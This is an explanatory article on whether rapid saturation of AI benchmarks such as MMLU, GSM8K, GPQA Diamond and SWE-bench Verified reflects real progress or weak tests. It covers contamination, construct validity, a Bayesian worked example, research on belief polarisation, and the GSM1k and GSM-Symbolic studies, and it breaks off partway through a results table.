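# Rapid benchmark saturation: evidence of AI progress or of weak tests

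## Benchmarks, saturation and the four tests in dispute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores inform decisions about which systems to deploy and how to regulate them. Four of the best-known benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, were hard for every model when they appeared, but scores on them climbed steeply within a few years. People who accept these scores disagree about whether they show fast and broad progress in AI or whether the tests were too weak to measure it.

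### How a score comes about

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The model writes out its working and ends with a number, which a program compares with the stored answer, 72. The score is the share of correct answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, gave credit only for an exact match.

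Multiple choice makes marking simpler still. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) showed each model up to five solved examples and then a new question. They counted the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

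The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real bugs in public Python software. The model gets a bug report and the program's code, and has to write a change that fixes the bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of automatic tests that decide the result. One set failed before the original programmers fixed the bug and passed afterwards, so passing it counts as solving the problem. The other set passed both before and after the fix, and is used to check whether the model's change breaks something else. The model has to pass both sets without seeing the tests.

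Benchmark scores also depend on who runs the test and how. Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates many models itself, found that one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% over 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with a claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but cannot say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt they used. Three older models scored 15% or less on the same test, worse than blind guessing, because they didn't write their answers in the required format.

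The spread is wider for programming tasks, where the model works inside a "scaffold", a program that supplies it with files and carries out its commands. OpenAI reports that on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. A score therefore depends on both the model and how it is run.

### Human baseline, ceiling and lost separation

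A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) includes both conditions in its definition and uses them to build a saturation index, which it applies to sixty benchmarks. The index excludes human performance.

A human baseline depends heavily on which people take the test. On MMLU, workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using 95th-percentile results from real exams where available and educated guesses elsewhere. GSM8K's problems are meant to be within reach of any bright middle-school pupil, but a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%, and OpenAI's own system scored 55% on the same problems. A test can still measure progress after models pass the human baseline.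 The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts human experts at about 81% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, and later models still had room to climb past 95%.

A test's ceiling is the highest score a sound solver could reach, often below 100% because some items are faulty. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contain errors that spoil them, which would put its ceiling above 98%. For most tests nobody knows the true ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead.

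Confusing a benchmark's maximum score with its human baseline can badly mislead readers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but every score in that passage is a percentage of human performance. On the leaderboard reproduced in the same report, the top model had solved 76.8% of the tasks in February 2026.

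A benchmark can no longer separate models when the gaps between their scores are small relative to sampling error. If a model's underlying success rate is *s* and the test has *n* questions, chance in the selection of questions moves the score by roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), the standard error. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error for a model with a 95% success rate is about 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at 2 to 3 points. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third place was 0.75 points, or about one and a half questions, which is too small to rank the models reliably. Vals AI now lists the test as archived.

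Models can also have similar scores far below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. This can end as soon as a better kind of model arrives. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, six leading models solved between 0% and 2% of it, and o3 then scored 25.2%.

### Faults a test can have

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The tasks in SWE-bench come from public GitHub pages, so training data taken from the internet may include the official fixes. OpenAI pointed out this risk when it released the Verified version.

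A benchmark item has an answer-key error, or label error, when its official answer or automatic check is wrong. In one task from the original SWE-bench, for example, a hidden test accepts a code change only if it issues a particular warning word for word, although the bug report never mentions a warning.

The usual defence against contamination is a held-out test, whose items developers keep out of the model's training data. The organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, scored o3 on a private set. Publishing the test items weakens this defence. Cobbe and colleagues split GSM8K into about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, but they put both sets online, where anyone gathering training data could pick up the test problems too.

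Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Some of MMLU's medical questions come from practice material for the US licensing exam, and choosing the right option out of four is different from treating a patient.

Doubts of this last kind predate the four tests. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU because models had overtaken people within a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and had matched them on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release. The same models were still well below people at understanding language as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the older tests missed important parts of understanding, and they expected their own to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". Critics can now make the same argument against MMLU, but they need independent evidence that models lack the ability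 in question, since a high score alone cannot show this.

### The four tests

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Epoch AI describes GPQA Diamond as a challenging, higher-quality subset of these questions. It has 198 questions, according to Mercor's *GPQA Diamond* page. SWE-bench Verified is also a subset, made up of 500 tasks that software developers screened for clear bug reports and fair tests.

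| Test | What an item looks like | Test items | Released | Best score at release | Score at or near the ceiling | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam question with four options, such as which damaged blood vessel explains a thyroid patient's blood results | 14,079 | September 2020 | 48.9% (UnifiedQA, September 2020) | 92.3% (o1-preview, September 2024) | Hendrycks and colleagues; Stanford HAI |
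| GSM8K | Word problem with a number as its answer, such as Natalia's clips | About 1,000 | October 2021 | 55% on a sample of problems (OpenAI's system, October 2021) | 97.72% (a Claude 3.5 Sonnet variant, 2024) | Cobbe and colleagues; OpenAI; Stanford HAI |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science problem in several steps, with four options that can be very similar | 198 | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4, 2023) | 93% (2025); 95.45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, September 2026) | Mercor; Stanford HAI; Stanford HAI; Vals AI |
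| SWE-bench Verified | Bug report and code; the model writes a fix, which hidden tests check | 500 | August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 76.8% (Claude 4.5 Opus, February 2026); true ceiling uncertain | OpenAI; Stanford HAI |

GSM8K is the clearest case of scores rising faster than expected. Cobbe and colleagues tried the standard method of the time, which was to train a GPT-3 model further on the 7,500 practice problems. They extended their results in a straight line and estimated that reaching 80% this way would take a model with 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3. They also had the model write 100 solutions and a second model pick the best, which improved scores about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. By 2023 the best score was 91%, and in 2024 models from several companies scored around 96%.

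Most of the improvement on MMLU came early. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and the last six points took another eighteen months. Stanford HAI notes that developers' MMLU scores can differ by as much as five points from those that academic researchers obtain later, so little of that six-point gain can be interpreted safely.

The SWE-bench Verified row is the least settled. The 76.8% comes from a leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold, and other set-ups give different scores. Stanford HAI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% in its entry on the model's release in September 2025, but at 71.4% on this leaderboard. The leaderboard's top ten models scored between 70.8% and 76.8%, a spread only slightly wider than chance could produce with 500 tasks. The first condition for saturation therefore nearly holds, and whether the second does depends on how many of the tasks have sound tests.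 If a fifth of the tasks had faulty tests, 76.8% would be close to the ceiling, but if almost none did, the models would have stagnated with about a quarter of the tasks unsolved.

The most quoted evidence of speed is a set of one-year gains reported by Stanford HAI. From 2023 to 2024, the best score rose by 48.9 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 18.8 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. On SWE-bench, it rose from 4.4% to 71.7%. A year later, Stanford HAI recorded a rise of about 30 points, to 38.3%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that excluded any that models could already answer when it was made.

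The two SWE-bench scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. The 4.4% dates from the end of 2023, when only the original set of 2,294 tasks existed, and the 71.7% is o3's score on the 500 screened tasks. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on both sets and got 16% on the original and 33.2% on the screened version, so changing the test alone doubled its score. If the 2023 system's score also doubled, it would rise from 4.4% to about 9%. Most of the rise in scores remains after this correction, though the correction doesn't show whether ability rose as much.

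The progress interpretation is that benchmarks saturate because models have become more capable in general. On this view, o3 scored 48.9 points higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond because it was much better at science, and a saturated test means only that researchers need a harder one.

If rapid saturation is evidence of weak tests, a benchmark saturates because it was shallow, leaked, easy to game or badly marked. Some of those 48.9 points would then reflect familiarity with the questions or their format, and the score would be a poor guide to what a model can do outside the test.

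## Why one saturated test can confirm two opposite beliefs

People with opposed views about the future of AI can agree about future test scores. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint essay by two such groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none.

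Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system could outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench. They disagree about what such scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a model could fix SWE-bench's bugs better than any programmer and still be unable to do a programmer's job. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that scores overstate real-world usefulness, but they think the gap is smaller. They treat some benchmarks, such as the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

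### The progress reading

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argued on the organisation's podcast that saturation is evidence of progress. He reasons that a model that does well on a benchmark will also do well on similar tasks, unless its developer trained it on the test itself, because machine learning generalises to cases similar to the training data. A model that saturates GPQA Diamond should therefore be able to solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems. Burnham doesn't claim that the score shows how much the model would help a working scientist, since the benchmark doesn't test that.

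He also points out that benchmarks have saturated in waves, each accompanied by a jump in ability that users could notice. GPT-4 brought fluency with language, "reasoning" models could then work through a problem at length before answering, and coding agents later began to finish programming tasks on their own. Leaked answers alone would not explain this pattern well, although each new kind of model was also trained on newer data.

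GPQA is Burnham's best example of a test that lasted. It came out before reasoning models, but he doesn't count it as saturated until the winter of 2025. Its makers had paid for many experts to review each question and to try questions from each other's fields. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says GPQA had "remarkable staying power", but also says that benchmarks made of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert several hours are now obsolete.

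Some test makers have underestimated the models even while trying to stay ahead of them. Tom Adamczewski, Burnham's colleague, designed MirrorCode to be very hard, yet models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. In each task, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation so that the new version behaves identically. The model can run the original program but can't see its source code. The hardest program that models had definitely rebuilt converts Markdown text into web pages, and the original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, but has no data on human times. The original code is public, so models may have seen it in training.

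Burnham's remaining evidence comes from outside the tests. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and revenue from customers is growing. He takes both as signs that the scores tracked something real. The investment is weaker evidence than the revenue because investors may have relied on the same scores.

### The weakness reading

Adamczewski is less confident than Burnham. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy and society than the world saw when models scored about 50%. He blames this partly on his own naivety, but he has seen the same thing happen repeatedly and suspects that long, complicated work is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark.

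In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extends this suspicion to most AI benchmarks, arguing that they predict real-world performance badly and so lack construct validity. She also argues that exams designed for people can mislead when a machine takes them. A medical licensing exam may work well for human candidates because examiners can make assumptions about how people think. A language model, however, can memorise material on a different scale, retrieve something close to a remembered answer, or exploit a shortcut in the questions. The same mark can therefore reflect different abilities in a doctor and a model.

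Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reason why this would keep happening. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of their case, tasks that are easy to measure tend to be unlike the complex, context-dependent work that professionals do. Benchmark makers need tasks that a program can grade, so they leave out much of what makes the job hard. On this account, benchmarks saturate first where grading is easiest, and people who track AI through benchmarks will regularly overestimate its effect on the world.

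Average scores also don't show how badly a system can fail. The two groups in the Asterisk essay agree that AI may solve a task well on average and still do far worse than any human in the worst case. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Princeton University researchers, commenting on draft US guidance for AI testing, report that benchmark evaluations measure accuracy almost exclusively. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add in *New Paper* that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring agents' reliability, and even a good definition of it.

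Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences in *Measuring what matters*, the broadest survey supporting the view that tests are weak, and found that very few tested capabilities rigorously. This makes it more likely that any given test is weak, but it can't show that a particular rise in scores reflected no real progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that test scores translate into work done, but they don't argue that the rises in scores were meaningless. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect slow effects on society even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because companies and institutions take time to adopt a technology. This position is compatible with believing that models improved a great deal.

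### Hardt's middle position

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts nearly everything their critics say. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists the criticisms that fixed tests narrow research, invite gaming, reward models that exploit quirks in the data, and transfer badly to the real world. In an article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes of such criticisms, "All of this is true." Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He still holds that competition on them has been the main way the field advances.

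Hardt explains the puzzle by separating rankings from scores. The main benchmark of the 2010s was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Models' accuracy on ImageNet doesn't carry over to other image collections, even similar ones, but their ranking largely does. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that they made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order. A benchmark can therefore measure a model's quality poorly and still help researchers pick the better of two designs.

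The Stanford AIMS Lab compares these two uses to a compass and a certificate. Defenders of benchmarks are thinking of the compass, which shows researchers which direction to take, while critics attack the certificate, which vouches for a level of ability. This explains why the two camps are often arguing about different things, but it does little to help anyone defend a saturated test. Such a test no longer ranks the top models, and ranking is the one property that Hardt defends. The test still gives high scores, but he agrees with the critics that scores on their own are unreliable.

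Hardt also doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as those of the ImageNet era. Nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, and a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material for the task before comparing them, which removes that advantage. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order of the strongest ones.

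### A worked example

Two careful people can draw opposite lessons from one saturated test, as a small calculation with made-up numbers shows. Let G be the statement "general capability rose" and W the statement "the test was weak". An optimist gives G a probability of 0.8 and W a probability of 0.2, while a sceptic gives G 0.2 and W 0.8. Both initially treat G and W as independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not by itself change their view of the other. They also agree that a test saturates with probability 0.9 if G or W or both are true, and with probability 0.05 if neither is.

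For both people, the probability that neither statement is true is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so each gives saturation a probability of 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.764. Because their forecasts are identical, a score-prediction contest could not show which of them was right about progress. The 2025 workshop had much the same problem.

Now the test saturates. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in G is the old belief, times the probability of saturation if G is true, divided by the overall probability of saturation:

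- Optimist: 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.764 = 0.94
- Sceptic: 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.764 = 0.24

The gap between them on G has grown from 0.60 to 0.71. On W the numbers are reversed, with the sceptic rising to 0.94 and the optimist to 0.24. The optimist is now more confident that AI has progressed, and the sceptic that the test was poor.

Both apply the rule correctly, but they react so differently because they disagree about how likely saturation would be without progress. The optimist trusts the test and thinks it would saturate without progress only 22% of the time. Saturation is then about four times as likely with progress as without it, which makes it strong evidence. The sceptic thinks the test would saturate 73% of the time even without progress, so saturation is only 1.2 times as likely with progress as without it.

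An audit of the test can bring the two people closer to agreement. Suppose the audit's verdict is always right. If it finds that the test was sound, W is false, and progress is the only good explanation left. The sceptic's belief in G rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04) = 0.82, and the optimist's rises to 0.99. If it finds that the test was weak, saturation had a probability of 0.9 whether or not capability rose. Saturation is then no evidence about G, so both people return to their starting beliefs.

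| | Optimist's belief in G | Sceptic's belief in G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Test saturates | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Test saturates, audit finds it sound | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Test saturates, audit finds it weak | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Test does not saturate | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

A flaw in the test removes the evidence for progress but isn't evidence against it. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from leaked questions that the models hadn't improved. An optimist who hears of the leak and stays at 0.94 makes the opposite mistake.

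The two people also expect different results from the audit. After saturation, the sceptic is 94% sure that the audit will find the test weak. That result would barely change their belief, so they may see little point in paying for an audit. But finding the test sound would change their belief more than any other event in the table. Researchers have since audited GSM8K, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified.

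### Where the example is too simple

Most real tests are partly sound and partly weak. Suppose scores on a public test rise by 50 points, and the same models improve by 40 points on new, unpublished questions of equal difficulty. About 40 points of the rise then came from better models and about 10 from weaknesses in the test. An auditor who had to give a yes-or-no verdict would label the public test weak and disregard all 50 points. Measuring how much of the rise also appears on new questions is usually more useful.

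General capability comes in degrees too, and people mean different things by it. Burnham thinks models have become much better at self-contained expert questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think models with excellent scores may still be unable to replace a software engineer. Both claims can be true, but in the example Burnham would have to vote for G, while Narayanan and Kapoor might vote against it.

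The example also has only one test, whereas models have saturated many. How much the others add depends on whether their weaknesses are independent. Suppose the same sceptic considers ten tests, each with its own separate 0.8 chance of being weak. If all ten saturate, the sceptic's belief in G rises from 0.20 to 0.67, because it is unlikely that all ten are weak. But if one shared fault would make all ten weak, for example because their answers are on the same websites, the belief rises only to 0.24, the same as after a single test. Many saturated benchmarks are therefore strong evidence for G only when the tests differ in where their questions come from, how they are marked and what they ask.

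Finally, G and W may not be independent. A developer that gathers more training data will probably get a more capable model and also pick up more leaked test questions. Contamination could then go together with real progress, which the example rules out.

### Biased assimilation

The optimist and the sceptic are ideal reasoners, and actual people may do worse. Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the best-known experiment on the subject in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each. The students then rated how well the researchers had done their work and reported, on a scale from −8 to +8, how far their own views had moved.

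Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence a rating 3.1 points higher than its rival's, while opponents gave it one 1.8 points lower. This is called biased assimilation, in which people take welcome evidence at face value and examine unwelcome evidence critically. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

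Later work supports the uneven ratings but casts doubt on the polarisation. The students had reported their own change of mind, and people can feel more convinced without their attitudes having changed. When other researchers compared attitudes measured before and after the reading, they didn't find polarisation. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that polarisation is real but infrequent.

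The original experiment also had no control group. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three experiments that did. For the first, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. They randomly assigned each person to see evidence in favour of gun control, evidence against it, or no evidence. If unwelcome evidence strengthened people's existing views, supporters of gun control who saw evidence against it should have ended up supporting it more strongly than supporters who saw none. Guess and Coppock found no such backlash in the groups where theory predicted it in any of the three experiments. People who changed their views generally changed them in the direction of the evidence.

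They also repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people. They found the same pattern, including the apparent polarisation, when they used the original method of analysis, but it disappeared when they compared randomly assigned groups. Their results are averages, so some individuals may still have moved the wrong way.

### When moving apart is rational

Even real polarisation needn't be a mistake. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two passers-by look at the board and agree that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other believes Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. Both have reasoned properly, but from different beliefs about who is playing white.

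Jern and colleagues work out which situations allow this. If the evidence depends only on the disputed hypothesis, and two people agree on how it does so, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions when another factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor. The example with G and W has this structure, since either can cause a test to saturate. With the numbers used there, however, the optimist and the sceptic both become more confident in G. Jern and colleagues would call that parallel updating, even though the gap widens. True divergence would require saturation to lower the sceptic's confidence in G, but in the example progress never makes saturation less likely.

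Mixed evidence can strengthen two opposite beliefs at once. In one model of the death-penalty experiment, Jern and colleagues assume that deterrence has four possible strengths, from very weak to very strong, and that studies are sometimes wrong. One study points to a very weak effect and another to a very strong one. A believer in deterrence has good reason to suspect an error in the first study, and a doubter has equally good reason to suspect one in the second. With the probabilities they chose, the believer's confidence that the death penalty works rises from 0.80 to about 0.85, and the doubter's falls from 0.20 to about 0.15. News about AI is often mixed in this way, as when a model gets a record score on an exam and then fails at a simple errand. An optimist can reasonably blame the failure on a poor set-up, and a sceptic can reasonably attribute the record to a poor test.

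It is less clear whether people reason this way. Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a medical puzzle with the same structure: four diseases in two classes, a chart of how common each disease was, and two contradictory test results. In one version, the correct response was to become more certain of the first diagnosis. When the researchers pointed out that the two tests couldn't both be accurate and asked which one to trust, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without this prompt, the most common response was to become less certain, which was wrong. Participants' prior beliefs shifted their answers in the predicted direction, but many didn't follow the theory.

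Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whatever colour comes up. No consistent set of probabilities allows this. Someone makes the same mistake if they take every low score as proof that models lack ability and every high score as proof that the test was weak, and become less convinced of progress both times. The sceptic in the example starts with a belief in G of 0.20, which falls to 0.08 if the test doesn't saturate. It must therefore rise if the test does saturate, because the two possible updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each outcome, have to average exactly 0.20.

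In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst draws a stricter conclusion from the same arithmetic. On standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal their best estimate of what they will rationally think later. So people who can predict that next year's AI news will leave them more sceptical should already be more sceptical. This holds even if people have different background beliefs of the kind that Jern and colleagues describe. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, so he rejects the standard assumptions.

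No published study seems to have measured how people change their beliefs about AI after news of a benchmark result. The nearest thing is Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. They suspect that disappointment with the model won some readers over. They found this strange because their argument doesn't depend on capabilities stalling, so a breakthrough the next day shouldn't have changed those readers' minds back. If they are right about the cause, some people react too strongly to a single release, whereas the death-penalty experiment suggests they would hold their existing beliefs more firmly.

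## GSM8K: school arithmetic checked with freshly written problems

A high score on GSM8K could mean that a model can do school arithmetic or that it has seen the problems before. The most direct way to find out is to test it on newly written problems of the same kind. School arithmetic suits this approach because writing and checking the problems doesn't require an expert.

In a typical GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The multiplication is easier than working out from the text what to multiply, including the 52 weeks, which the problem doesn't state. One mistake makes the answer wrong, so a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right would solve only about 66% (0.9⁴) of four-step problems. Researchers therefore took a high score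 as a sign that a model could reason through several steps, although a model that had memorised the solutions would also score highly.

### GSM1k: new problems in the same style

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested more than 60 models on both GSM8K and GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on the new set and kept it private. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and had to write a new one with that number of steps, without using a chatbot. Reviewers checked the problems, then other people solved them without seeing the intended answers. Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this step, and 1,375 of those passed a final quality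 check. The answers still tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which might have made the new set harder, so Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 problems.

To check that the two sets were equally difficult, Zhang and colleagues asked 19 people to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets, but this check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either set even in its largest version.

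For every model, the prompt included five solved GSM8K practice problems before each question. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a second prompt that used solved examples from elsewhere. The table gives some of their results, with scores in per cent and drops in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
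| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

A model's score can drop on the new problems because the model was familiar with the old ones or with material close to them, or because the new problems are harder. If the two sets are equally difficult, familiarity explains the whole drop. Even if they aren't, comparing models of similar strength helps, because harder problems should lower their scores by about the same amount. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored nearly the same on GSM8K, but on the new problems Llama lost 6.2 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo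 lost 0.9, a gap that a difference in difficulty can't easily explain.

The exact size of a drop is less certain because it depends on the prompt. With the second prompt, Llama's drop shrank to 2.3 points. One of DeepSeek's mathematics models scored 19% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76% with the second, and its result on the new problems went from 3.1 points above its GSM8K score to 6.4 points below. The overall pattern varies less than the individual figures. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and version, while the best models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. The April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro is a partial exception. It dropped 3.5 points with the second prompt, but the version released a month later showed no drop with that prompt.

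Chance in the selection of problems could change the difference between GPT-4o's scores on GSM8K and on the freshly written problems by about one point, so its true drop on the new problems was probably no more than about two points. Nearly all of the rise from the best score of 55% in 2021 to GPT-4o's 93% would therefore have appeared on an unleaked test.

GSM1k shows that a test's weakness depends partly on the model being tested, which the worked example with an optimist and a sceptic did not consider. GSM8K overstated what Yi-6B-Chat could do by about eight points but was accurate for GPT-4o. In 2024, someone tracking the best models could therefore largely rely on GSM8K scores, but a company choosing between small models had good reason to distrust them.

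Even the models with the largest drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved half of GSM1k, roughly the same share as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. It couldn't have memorised those answers, because the problems had never been published.

GSM1k copies GSM8K's style, so training a model on a huge number of artificial problems in that style will raise its scores on both tests. A high GSM1k score can therefore show that a model has learned to solve this type of problem, but not that it can do arithmetic in messier settings.

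### How much leaked questions explain

Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence that the models had seen the test problems in training. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems, averaged per character, and compared this with how far the model's score dropped on GSM1k. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K problems tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that some models had partly memorised the test, but it leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

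Several models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the GSM8K problems fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that judged steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that correct GSM8K reasoning leaked in that way. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, although they assigned the test high probability and their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also fit a model to a test without leaking any questions, by gathering similar training material or by keeping the version of the model that scores best.

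It is less clear why the best models avoided overfitting. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the answers gave them little advantage. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the training data for its largest model alone. If they are right, finding test questions in a model's training data doesn't by itself show that its score is inflated.

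### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

Researchers can also alter existing problems, which takes less work than writing new ones and gives an unlimited supply. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables and set conditions on them, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models.

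GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of the problems. One original problem gives the price per minute of a call from a phone booth and a lower price after ten minutes. The first harder version adds a third price after 25 minutes, and the second also adds a discount on large bills. A final set, GSM-NoOp, adds a remark meant to have no effect on the answer. In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

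| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
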